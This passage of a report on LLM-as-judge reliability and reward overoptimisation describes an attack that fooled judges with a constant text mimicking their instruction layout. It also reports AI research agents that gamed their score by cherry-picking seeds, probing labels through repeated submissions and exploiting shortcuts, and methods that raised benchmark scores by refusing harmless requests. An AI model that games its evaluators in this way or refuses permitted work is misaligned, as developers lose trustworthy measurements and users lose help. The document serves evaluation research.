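Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested how far a judge's score can depart from quality. Their "null model" ignores the prompt and always returns the same text, so a human rater would never prefer it to a real answer. Simple self-praise produced win rates below 1%. They then wrote a text that imitated the layout of the judge's instructions, so that the judge misread which text it was supposed to compare. They improved this text by automated search, without using the benchmarks' prompts.

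| Benchmark | Constant response | Best verified real model at the time |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Zheng, Pang and colleagues gave the same response to every prompt on AlpacaEval and got a win rate of 76.9% before correction for length. The correction raised this win rate because the response was short. Swapping the order in which the judge saw the two responses didn't help either, because the text was designed to work in both positions.

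An honest developer is unlikely to produce such a response by accident, and anyone who read twenty responses would notice the problem immediately. But the result shows that a high score from a judge doesn't guarantee even minimal quality, and any process that searches widely for high scores might find a less obvious version of the same weakness. The judge was a 2023 version of GPT-4, and the same text may not work on newer judges.

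All three benchmarks were still used in 2026, but more often as one score among many or as a source of prompts than as the main evidence of a model's quality. Yang and colleagues took prompts from AlpacaEval, Soumik tested judges on MT-Bench, and the Apertus 1.5 team would have reported Arena-Hard scores if the benchmark's judge had been available.

### Questions the judge cannot answer

A judge that can't answer a question correctly has to rely on how plausible a response looks. If the judge would have made the same mistake as the policy, the wrong answer will look right. Better instructions about position or style can't fix this, because they don't supply the missing knowledge.

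The typical result is leniency. Ahmed, Sahai and Leong, in *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, had 14 models evaluate one another's feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The judges recognised more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect. Taking those limits as exact values, a policy that is right with probability p gets a pass rate of

0.96p + 0.75(1 − p) = 0.75 + 0.21p

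Suppose a judge accepts 96% of correct responses and 75% of incorrect ones. A policy that is right 60% of the time would score 87.6%, and one that is right 80% of the time would score 91.8%. The 20-point improvement shrinks to about 4 points, which a developer could easily miss. Overall agreement hides the problem when most responses are correct. If 90% are correct, this judge is right about 89% of the time.

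Language-model judges risk misgrading answers on specialist subjects. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports tests of three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears public procurement disputes. The models scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the examiners expected more than 90, and a language model's grades differed substantially from the examiners'. Newer models would presumably score higher and grade more like the examiners.

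A judge needs less knowledge to compare an answer with a reference than to solve the problem itself. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on language teaching, has its judge mark each criterion as passed or failed against an expert's answer. The judge's verdicts agreed well with human ones (a kappa of 0.746), although this figure doesn't measure how much the references contributed. An expert writes each reference only once, and it can be reused for every later variant.

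A reference answer written by another model passes that model's mistakes on to the judge. References may not help at all on tasks with many different good answers, such as the brainstorming tasks in Tülu 3's HREF benchmark. They also changed the self-preference of most judges in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, so a developer who adds references should repeat the earlier tests.

### A consistent judge of agents

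When a model acts through tools, a judge can also err by grading the conversation instead of the result. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) studies this error on tau2-bench, where a model acts as a customer service agent for an airline or a shop and can change database records. A written policy defines which changes it may make. Im ran each of 90 tasks three times with each pairing of two agent models and four combinations of safeguards, for a total of 2,160 episodes.

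The benchmark's native scoring compares the final database and the agent's actions with a correct solution. Im also had a judge, GPT-4.1-mini, read each transcript without the solution or the policy and decide whether the agent had succeeded. When the judge assessed the same episode twice, it repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with native scoring on only 56.2% of episodes, and it passed 92.3% of the episodes that native scoring failed.

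Two people then labelled 120 episodes without seeing the automatic verdicts. For task correctness, their final labels matched native scoring on an estimated 81.8% of episodes and matched the judge on 58.4%. The judge's verdicts were consistent but barely more accurate than passing every episode, which would have matched the labels on 56.8%.

In 11 of the labelled episodes, the agent made a change that the policy forbade, such as cancelling a reservation that did not qualify. The judge passed all 11, and did so again when Im added the policy to its prompt, perhaps because the conversations ended politely and the customer got what they asked for. Im repeated the test with complete transcripts and stronger judges.

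| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Fully correct episodes failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Native scoring | 0 | 9 |
| Rule-based check | 0 | 2 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer reasoning model, did better, though 11 cases are too few for a precise rate. With the policy in its prompt, it caught every forbidden change but also wrongly marked as failures 40 of the 55 episodes in which the agent had done everything right. Adding the policy made the model stricter but no better at telling good episodes from bad.

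The rule-based check tests only whether the task called for a change to the database and whether one occurred. Its perfect result on the 11 cases is guaranteed, because Im counted an episode as a forbidden change only if the task called for none. The check missed 29 of the 53 episodes labeled by humans as having a wrong decision about changing data, mostly because the agent made the right kind of change with the wrong content or at the wrong time. Still, no judge matched the human labels for task correctness significantly better than this check, even though the check uses only one fact about the correct outcome and the strong models read the whole transcript.

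The human labels are less reliable on whether the agent followed the policy. The two annotators, Im and a colleague, had a kappa of only 0.31 on that question after a second round, and no evaluator did better than a rule that labeled every episode compliant. Developers who run automated audits should check the grader against a record of the agent's actions where one exists.

### An audit routine

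Google published guidance on auditing LLM judges in October 2026. According to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), it recommends repeating the same judgement to measure stability, comparing the judge with human experts using a statistic that corrects for chance, and using several judges, each scoring one criterion, with at least two different models assessing the same output. These steps are sensible, but Im's judge would have passed the stability check, and using different models can't reveal errors they share. The routine below therefore adds tests with a known correct result.

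1. Fix the judge's version and prompt, and read the exact text it receives. One of Im's safeguards rejected valid requests because its program had cut the customer's identity check out of the conversation. Keep a set of old responses and score them again before each round of comparisons. Scale's *smoothing out llm variance*, from a company that sells data and evaluation services, describes identical tests whose results shifted by 10% to 15% from one day to the next.
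2. Judge a sample of pairs in both orders, and several of them twice in the same order. Conflicts that appear only after a swap are due to position. Use pairs as close in quality as the variants under comparison.
3. Take 100 of the policy's own responses and make four altered copies of each: one padded without new content, one with its formatting removed, one with an important fact changed, and one replaced by a fixed, irrelevant text. The judge should show no strong preference between the original and the unformatted copy, should not favour the padded one, and should nearly always reject the last two.
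4. Have people label a set that includes plenty of bad responses. Report the share of good responses that the judge passes and the share of bad ones that it catches as separate figures. If it catches few, add reference answers or a check by a program, and test again.
5. Repeat important comparisons with a judge from another family, and read the cases where the two disagree. Read some where they agree as well, because shared errors will be among those.

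*Judge Reliability Harness*, a tool for testing judges from the research organisation RAND (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), may save some of the programming. With 100 responses, four altered copies of each and both orders, the third step takes 800 verdicts, or about $8 at one cent each. A developer can therefore afford to repeat it after every major stage of training, when the policy's responses may have changed enough to expose a bias that did not matter before.

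## What happens when a metric is optimised

Agreement with human raters and tests for bias show how well a metric works on the responses a model gives when the metric is validated. Optimisation changes those responses, because a policy in training produces more of whatever scores highly. This can include kinds of response that were too rare to appear in the validation study, and the metric may score them very inaccurately. A metric that matched human judgement before training can therefore stop matching it afterwards.

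### Goodhart's law and its variants

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone tries to use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a guide to open problems in the theory of AI agents, traces Goodhart's law to this observation. The better-known wording, about measures that become targets, came two decades later. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant have since distinguished four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

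In the regressional variant, the metric is true quality plus random error, so choosing the highest score partly selects for lucky errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the size of the effect when quality X and error Z are independent and normally distributed. If both have a mean of zero, the average true quality of responses with the score x is

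x · Var(X) / ( Var(X) + Var(Z) )

If a metric's error varies as much as quality does, a response that scores 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point better in quality. More optimisation still improves quality, but half as fast as it raises the score, so this variant can't explain a decline in quality.

The extremal variant of Goodhart's law occurs when optimisation pushes responses outside the range where the metric was accurate. For example, if longer answers are better throughout a reward model's training data, the policy may learn to write answers far longer than any in that data. Gao and colleagues saw trained models give very long answers where people would have preferred a short one.

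In the causal variant, the metric and the goal share a cause, so changing one need not change the other. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. In the adversarial variant, someone games the metric on purpose, as Zheng, Pang and colleagues did with their constant response. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to game the metric, and warned that their results might not hold for models that could.

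El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of over-optimising a metric depends on the tail of its error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. Over-optimisation is more likely to be harmful, rather than merely useless, when the tail is long.

### An example with three outputs

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a small example in which a model has three possible outputs for a prompt. The proxy score is 0.6 times the true quality plus 0.4 times a spurious feature, such as an authoritative tone.

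| Output | Starting probability | True quality | Spurious feature | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Output C has the highest proxy score and the lowest quality. But it is rare, and the metric correctly ranks A above B, so the correlation between proxy score and quality across the starting model's outputs is about 0.88. A validation study of 100 outputs would include C about twice, and most developers would accept the metric.

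Suppose the developer now applies reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. For a reward r and penalty coefficient β, the best possible policy is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( r(y) / β )

The formula multiplies each output's starting probability by a factor that grows with the output's reward, and a smaller β widens the differences between these factors. The quality values in the first and last rows below come from Gans, and the other figures follow from the formula.

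| β | KL from start | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Mean proxy score | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 49.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 77.1% | 19.0% | 3.8% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 0.60 | 91.7% | 1.7% | 6.6% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 76.8% | 0.0% | 23.2% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 2.30 | 31.0% | 0.0% | 69.0% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
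| Close to 0 | 3.91 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

At first, training mostly replaces B with A, which improves true quality. Once B is gone, training can raise the score further only by replacing A with C. Between the third row and the last, the proxy score rises by just 0.021, while true quality falls by more than half.

Best-of-n sampling has the same problem, because it selects C whenever C is among the n draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. Average quality peaks at 0.844 with n = 4. At n = 19 it drops below the average for a single random draw, and at n = 64 it is 0.54.

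### Human ratings of optimised summaries

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, found this rise and fall with human raters. They trained a reward model on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, then trained PPO policies against it with different KL penalties. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with those written by the original posters. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, human preference fell increasingly short of the reward model's predictions, and eventually the two were negatively correlated.

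They ran a similar test on ROUGE, which measures the overlap between a summary and a human-written reference. Using best-of-n sampling with n up to 2,048, they optimised separately for ROUGE and for each of three reward models. Human preference peaked sooner with ROUGE, and at a much lower level.

ROUGE also became less accurate without anyone optimising it. It matched labellers' preferences in about 57% of comparisons between summaries from the supervised models, but in only about 50% for a policy trained on human feedback, no better than chance. The reward models still matched 62% of preferences in those comparisons. A developer therefore can't assume that an old validation result holds for a much-improved policy, even if the policy was never trained on the metric.

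It is difficult to know when to stop optimising, but the method worked despite the decline. Stiennon and colleagues trained their final 6.7-billion-parameter policy against a later reward model, and its summaries beat the human-written ones about 65% of the time after correction for length.

### Overoptimisation curves and their peaks

Tracing such curves for many settings would take a huge number of human ratings, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model in place of human raters. This fixed "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised a policy against each one. They treated the gold model's score as the true reward.

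They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence follows directly from n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives a d of about 2.4 for n = 1,000. The gain in gold score, R, fitted two curves:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d (a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (a − b log d)

The coefficient a represents the early gains, and b represents how quickly they erode. Both depend on the method and on the reward model's size and training data. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it with an experiment up to n = 60,000. The curve for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right very close to that point.

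Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n, a − 2bd = 0, so

d* = a / 2b and R(d*) = a² / 4b

For reinforcement learning, a − b log d − b = 0, so

d* = exp( a/b − 1 ) and R(d*) = b · d*

For example, if a is 1 and b is 0.25, best-of-n peaks at d = 2, which is a KL of 4, or n of about 147. Halving b would double both the peak distance and the peak gain. The peak for reinforcement learning is much harder to predict because it depends exponentially on a/b. If a/b is 4, underestimating it by 10% makes the predicted KL at the peak less than half the true value.

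A developer doesn't have to stop exactly at the peak. If x is the distance divided by d*, the share of the maximum gain achieved is 1 − (1 − x)² for best-of-n and x(1 − log x) for reinforcement learning.

| Distance relative to the peak | Gain kept, best-of-n | Gain kept, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 94% | 97% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 0% | 61% |

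Larger reward models had a smaller b, so developers could optimise against them for longer. More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL.

More surprisingly, Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty was no better than stopping training early. At a given KL, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, and they tested only PPO. Still, it is a reason not to rely on the penalty alone to prevent over-optimisation.

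The main weakness of the study is that its "true" reward came from another model. One sample question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, best-of-n picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With n = 100, it picked an answer about tornadoes, which had a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes damaging vehicles, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the correct answer. The gold model therefore also makes mistakes, and the experiment can't measure how far optimisation exploits errors that both models share. Stiennon and colleagues' human ratings support the general shape of the curves, but not the particular formulas.

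### DPO and related methods

DPO can overoptimise even though it has no separate reward model, because the policy still learns from a limited set of preferences. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found overoptimisation in DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC, on models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters.

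They used GPT-4's win rates as the measure of true quality, so the decline they found is in an LLM judge's opinion. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning curve, so the data don't distinguish between Gao and colleagues' two formulas.

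Length explained only part of the overoptimisation. Smaller models and models with a tighter KL budget relied more on length as a sign of quality. Correcting for length in the training objective did not fix the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how their coefficients depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL budget, the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

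√ min( log M, K )

Choosing a response is like picking the largest of many random numbers using only a set of M comparisons. A small KL budget, K, limits how selective the policy can be. Once K exceeds about log M, the comparisons don't contain enough information to support finer choices, so further optimisation can't help and may do harm. The KL budget should therefore grow with log M. Ignoring constants, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

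Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain under best-of-n sampling and log M explained 99.0%, a difference too small to distinguish between them. The results for the larger proxies favoured √log M. The general pattern of slowly diminishing returns also held when random noise changed about a third of the labels.

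Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so some of the benefit attributed to more comparisons may have come from a greater variety of prompts. The smallest dataset covered only two prompts. They also simulated reinforcement learning by reweighting sampled responses, without training a policy, and list tests with human preferences as future work.

### When quality does not decline

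Optimising an imperfect metric doesn't always reduce true quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that a reward model that scores every response 5 points too high still ranks them perfectly, so optimising against it is harmless. Independent, normally distributed errors slow the improvement without reversing it. Wahi also cites Khalaf and colleagues, who identify four ways true quality can change as optimisation increases: a steady rise, a rise followed by a fall, an immediate fall, and a fall followed by a recovery.

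A developer can't predict from average accuracy which pattern to expect, because the outcome depends on the metric's errors among the highest-scoring responses. Best-of-n sampling tests this directly, without any training. The developer uses the metric to pick the best of n responses, with n set to 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256, then asks people to compare each set of picks with the same reference answers. If the win rate falls between 64 and 256 while the metric score keeps rising, the metric is unsafe to optimise that far.

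The result is also informative about reinforcement learning, provided that best-of-n and PPO policies are compared at equal proxy score rather than equal KL. Stiennon and colleagues found that policies with the same average proxy score were of similar quality, although PPO had moved further from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found a broadly similar relationship, except that PPO lagged at first and later reached a higher peak.

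A metric can also appear safe to optimise because the evaluator shares its errors. In AlpacaFarm, the win rate never fell when the same GPT-4 prompt was used to generate the preferences and judge the outputs.

### Optimising against LLM judges

When an LLM judge supplies the training signal, the policy learns from one model's approximation of human preferences. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of how models exploit faulty rewards, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that the signal inherits the judge's blind spots and biases, which the policy can learn to exploit. One policy in Lai and colleagues' experiment collapsed, which is consistent with this argument because their reward models, like an LLM judge, reasoned in writing.

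Changing a model's prompt can have the same effect as training it. Wahi describes a production system in which one prompt revision raised a judge's pass rate for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revised prompt led the model to use the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects, which was its actual job, did not change. This is one incident, not a controlled experiment, but it is relevant to any developer who edits prompts until a judge approves the output.

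### A legal model that stopped answering

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, used a much cruder metric. They trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt. The reward was a weighted sum of the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length of the response, so it did not depend on whether the answer was correct.

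On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50.0%, which is chance level, to 7.2%, mainly because the model had almost stopped giving answers. The prompt required a final line with "Yes" or "No", and the share of responses with a valid answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. The average response length rose from 107 words to 193.

The reward kept rising with length up to about 308 words, but the limit of 256 tokens stopped responses well before that, so many may have been cut off before the final line. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't tell whether this or a learned tendency not to commit explains the missing answers, and that testing the same model with a higher limit would distinguish the two. Among the roughly 35 responses that did contain an answer, 65.7% were correct, compared with 55.6% before training. This sample is too small to show that the model kept its legal ability, and on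 a smaller test set only one of five answers was correct.

The reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7 during the run despite the collapse, which shows how misleading the training curve can be. But nobody would choose this reward for a real product, so the experiment can't establish how likely a collapse is with a sensible metric.

### The winner's curse

Choosing the finished variant with the highest score also optimises the metric, even if none of the variants was trained on it. If 20 variants are equally good, the highest score overestimates quality by about 3.3 points on average. This is because the largest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, and one standard deviation here is about 1.8 points. The calculation assumes independent errors, as when each variant is tested on its own set of 805 prompts. The overestimate grows slowly with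 the number of variants.

| Equally good variants | Average overestimate of the best (points) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 3.3 |
| 50 | 4.0 |
| 200 | 4.8 |

Real variants differ in quality, and the regressional formula gives the share of the winner's lead that comes from those differences. If true quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner of 20 will score about 3.8 points above the average variant, but only about 0.9 points of that lead will reflect better quality. Choosing the winner is still right, since it is probably better than a variant picked at random, but it would be a mistake to report its score as an estimate of its quality.

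Developers normally use the same prompts for every variant, which reduces the problem. If the prompts happen to be easy, every variant's score rises and none gains an advantage. If the errors in the variants' scores have a correlation of ρ, the average overestimate is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). The overestimate of 3.3 points falls to 2.3 at a correlation of 0.5 and to 1.5 at 0.8.

Scoring all the variants on the same prompts does not remove the error they share, so each score is still uncertain by 1.8 points as an estimate of performance on other prompts. The remedy is to score the winner once on fresh prompts and report that result. A drop of 3 points on the fresh prompts is normal. Rescoring matters more when an automated search tries hundreds or thousands of methods.

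### What to monitor during training

A developer can't tell from the training reward alone when it has stopped tracking quality, and so needs other signals. KL divergence is the easiest to obtain, because the training program usually calculates it for the penalty anyway. For a fixed method and reward model, it is a reasonable guide to when quality will peak. But a threshold from one set-up doesn't apply to another, because PPO uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, and the peak moves with the size of the reward model. In the three-output example, quality peaks at a KL of 0.60 and is back to its starting level at 1.10, so a developer watching only KL would have had little warning. Sahoo and Shenk's run collapsed even though it included a KL penalty.

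Developers could have seen that collapse from response length by the halfway point. Responses averaged 136 tokens at step 5 and about 250 over the second half of the run, just under the 256-token limit. Developers should also track the share of responses that reach the limit. Length is less informative in the other studies. Stiennon and colleagues' policies wrote longer summaries partly because labellers liked them, and Rafailov and colleagues still found overoptimisation after correcting for length.

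A second metric helps only if it can detect the failure. During training, Sahoo and Shenk tracked a correctness score that gave 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. On the test questions, that score would have fallen only from 0.10 to about 0.04 while accuracy dropped by 43 points, because a model that never answers scores about the same as one that guesses. The share of responses with a valid answer would have shown the problem immediately. A poor second metric can also cause a false alarm. People preferred the summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' feedback-trained models, but those models scored slightly lower on ROUGE than the supervised ones. For DPO, GPT-4's win rates worked better as a second metric because they revealed the decline.

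Fresh human labels are the most reliable signal, and they revealed the decline in Stiennon and colleagues' experiment. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. The distance d is then roughly proportional to the number of steps, so evenly spaced checkpoints are evenly spaced along the curve. Five checks with 805 human comparisons each would have cost about $1,200 at AlpacaFarm's prices.

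Checks of that size detect a decline late. Suppose the win rate follows the curve for reinforcement learning and rises by 10 points at its peak. The results of two independent tests with 805 prompts each have to differ by about 4.9 points to rule out chance, and the policy doesn't lose that much until d is about 2.1 times its value at the peak. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint makes the test more sensitive. Fitting a curve through all the checkpoints is also better than picking the checkpoint with the highest score, because that score is subject to the winner's curse.

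The same labels can improve the reward model. If a developer covers a total distance d in k equal rounds and retrains the reward model before each one, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an additional gain of

b · d · log k

This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and it must fail for very large k. The extra gain comes from reducing the errors represented by b, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to the extremal variant. Retraining in rounds does not reduce the regressional part. Stiennon and colleagues trained their next reward model on more than 8,000 new comparisons between summaries by policies trained against the previous one, so its training data included the kinds of summary that optimisation had produced.

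## AI agents that search for alignment methods by benchmark score

Developers who rely on automatic metrics usually still decide what to try next, but in two studies from the Anthropic Fellows Program, a research scheme run by Claude's developer, AI agents made that decision. The agents proposed training methods, wrote and ran the code, and used the scores to plan their next attempt. Because almost every decision in the search rested on an automatic metric, these studies are a good test of how far development based on such metrics can go.

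### Performance gap recovered

The first study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026), was about weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. People would face a similar problem if they had to supervise models more capable than themselves. The weak model, or teacher, had 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong model, or student, had 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses was better.

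Their metric was performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the student's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right on 60% of pairs and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 70% using the teacher's labels has recovered 10 of the 20 points, so its PGR is 0.5. Dividing by the gap magnifies noise, since a one-point error in the student's accuracy would change this PGR by 0.05.

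Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents that shared code and findings reached 0.97 in five days. That took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the 0.97 is not a clean test result. Results on other tasks are better evidence. The researchers applied two of the agents' methods to checking mathematical solutions and computer code, adjusting only the settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still about double the human baseline. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse.

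The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes this method as the agents' most effective, but Wen, Qiu and colleagues give its PGR as 0.78, so the trial did not test the method that reached 0.97. They suspect that their way of extracting the model's preferences was too simple. One failed trial is weak evidence that the agents' methods don't work on large models, but in this case a high PGR on small models did not predict a clear improvement in production.

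### How the agents gamed the score

Some agents raised their scores without solving the problem. On mathematics, one found that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so the student did not need its teacher. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored highest, or worked out the correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking the score. The researchers disqualified the entries they detected. They had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

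Two common safeguards did little to prevent gaming. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions. The researchers had also built test sets from different or harder problems, but the shortcuts in mathematics and code worked on those too. A held-out test can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on it, so Wen, Qiu and colleagues recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

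### Ten failures and one score

The August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), used stronger safeguards. Its agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten kinds of misbehaviour, one at a time, in open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents worked in parallel on each kind for up to 48 hours. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

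The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions, and they never saw the test examples. They were not allowed to train on benchmark data or on the outputs of a stronger model. Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read each method's code before it could run.

Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated the closed fraction, the share of the distance to a perfect score that the method had covered:

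c = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the untrained model's score. On one hallucination benchmark it was 0.577, so a method that raised the score to 0.80 would have a closed fraction of 0.223/0.423, or 53%. The calculation resembles PGR, but its ceiling is a perfect score, which the model may be unable to reach.

The agents' target was the geometric mean of the closed fractions. For k benchmarks, this is

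(c₁ × c₂ × … × cₖ)^(1/k)

and the score is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. An ordinary average would let a large gain on two benchmarks hide a failure on the third.

| Closed fractions on three benchmarks | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

The drawback is that noise on the weakest benchmark has a large effect on the overall score. The benchmarks had around 200 examples on average, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the third benchmark in the second row has a baseline of 0.5, its closed fraction of 0.1 has a standard error of 0.07. If that fraction were one standard error lower or higher, the overall score would be 0.29 or 0.52.

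### Selection, final test and results

For each failure, Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark from the agents and used it to choose among the leading methods. They then tested the chosen method with Petri, the automated audit tool. The audit could serve as the final test because they had not selected anything by its Petri score. Some hidden benchmarks were less independent than others. The one for prompt injection put the model in a new setting, as an agent with tools, but those for power seeking and privacy were unused parts of benchmarks the agents had optimised for.

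The best method for each failure closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on the benchmarks that the agents were optimising.

| Failure | Behaviour that the benchmarks penalise | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Stating something the model knows to be false, under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data or tool output | 79% |
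| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request in a disguised form | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the content | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or acting on personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that the given source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without the knowledge to do so | 39% |
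| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. Petri scores improved for almost every failure and conversation length, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The agents also beat the best of 30 methods proposed by 28 safety researchers, on all seven failures the researchers had chosen. On jailbreaks, for example, Chen and colleagues report that the best human idea closed 10% of the gap. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea but could not see a score and revise, whereas the agents made roughly 150 attempts at each failure, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The result is better evidence that making many attempts helps than that the agents had good ideas.

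### Optimising a single benchmark

Chen and colleagues tested whether the variety of benchmarks mattered by giving one team of agents a single prompt-injection benchmark. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks that the main study had also optimised, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, where the negative figure means the model had become worse. It closed 69.4% on the main study's hidden benchmark, so a developer with only that held-out test would have concluded that the method generalised well.

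The researchers repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams, each optimising a different benchmark. Every team improved on its own benchmark, but the average change on benchmarks it had not seen was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. Refusing more requests was an easy way to score higher. On one benchmark, methods that failed a separate check for excessive refusal closed 95.2% of the gap, compared with 43.1% for those that passed. At worst, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

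### Weighing the August results

Each percentage in the table is the best of about 150 noisy scores, so it is biased upward (the winner's curse), as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The results on the hidden benchmarks and in the audits are less affected, because the agents could not use those scores to select methods.

The audits suggest that some of the improvement was specific to the benchmarks. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different places on the leaderboard. Petri's scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

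| Model audited | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Lowest-ranked method with a positive score | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method near the 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Method near the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
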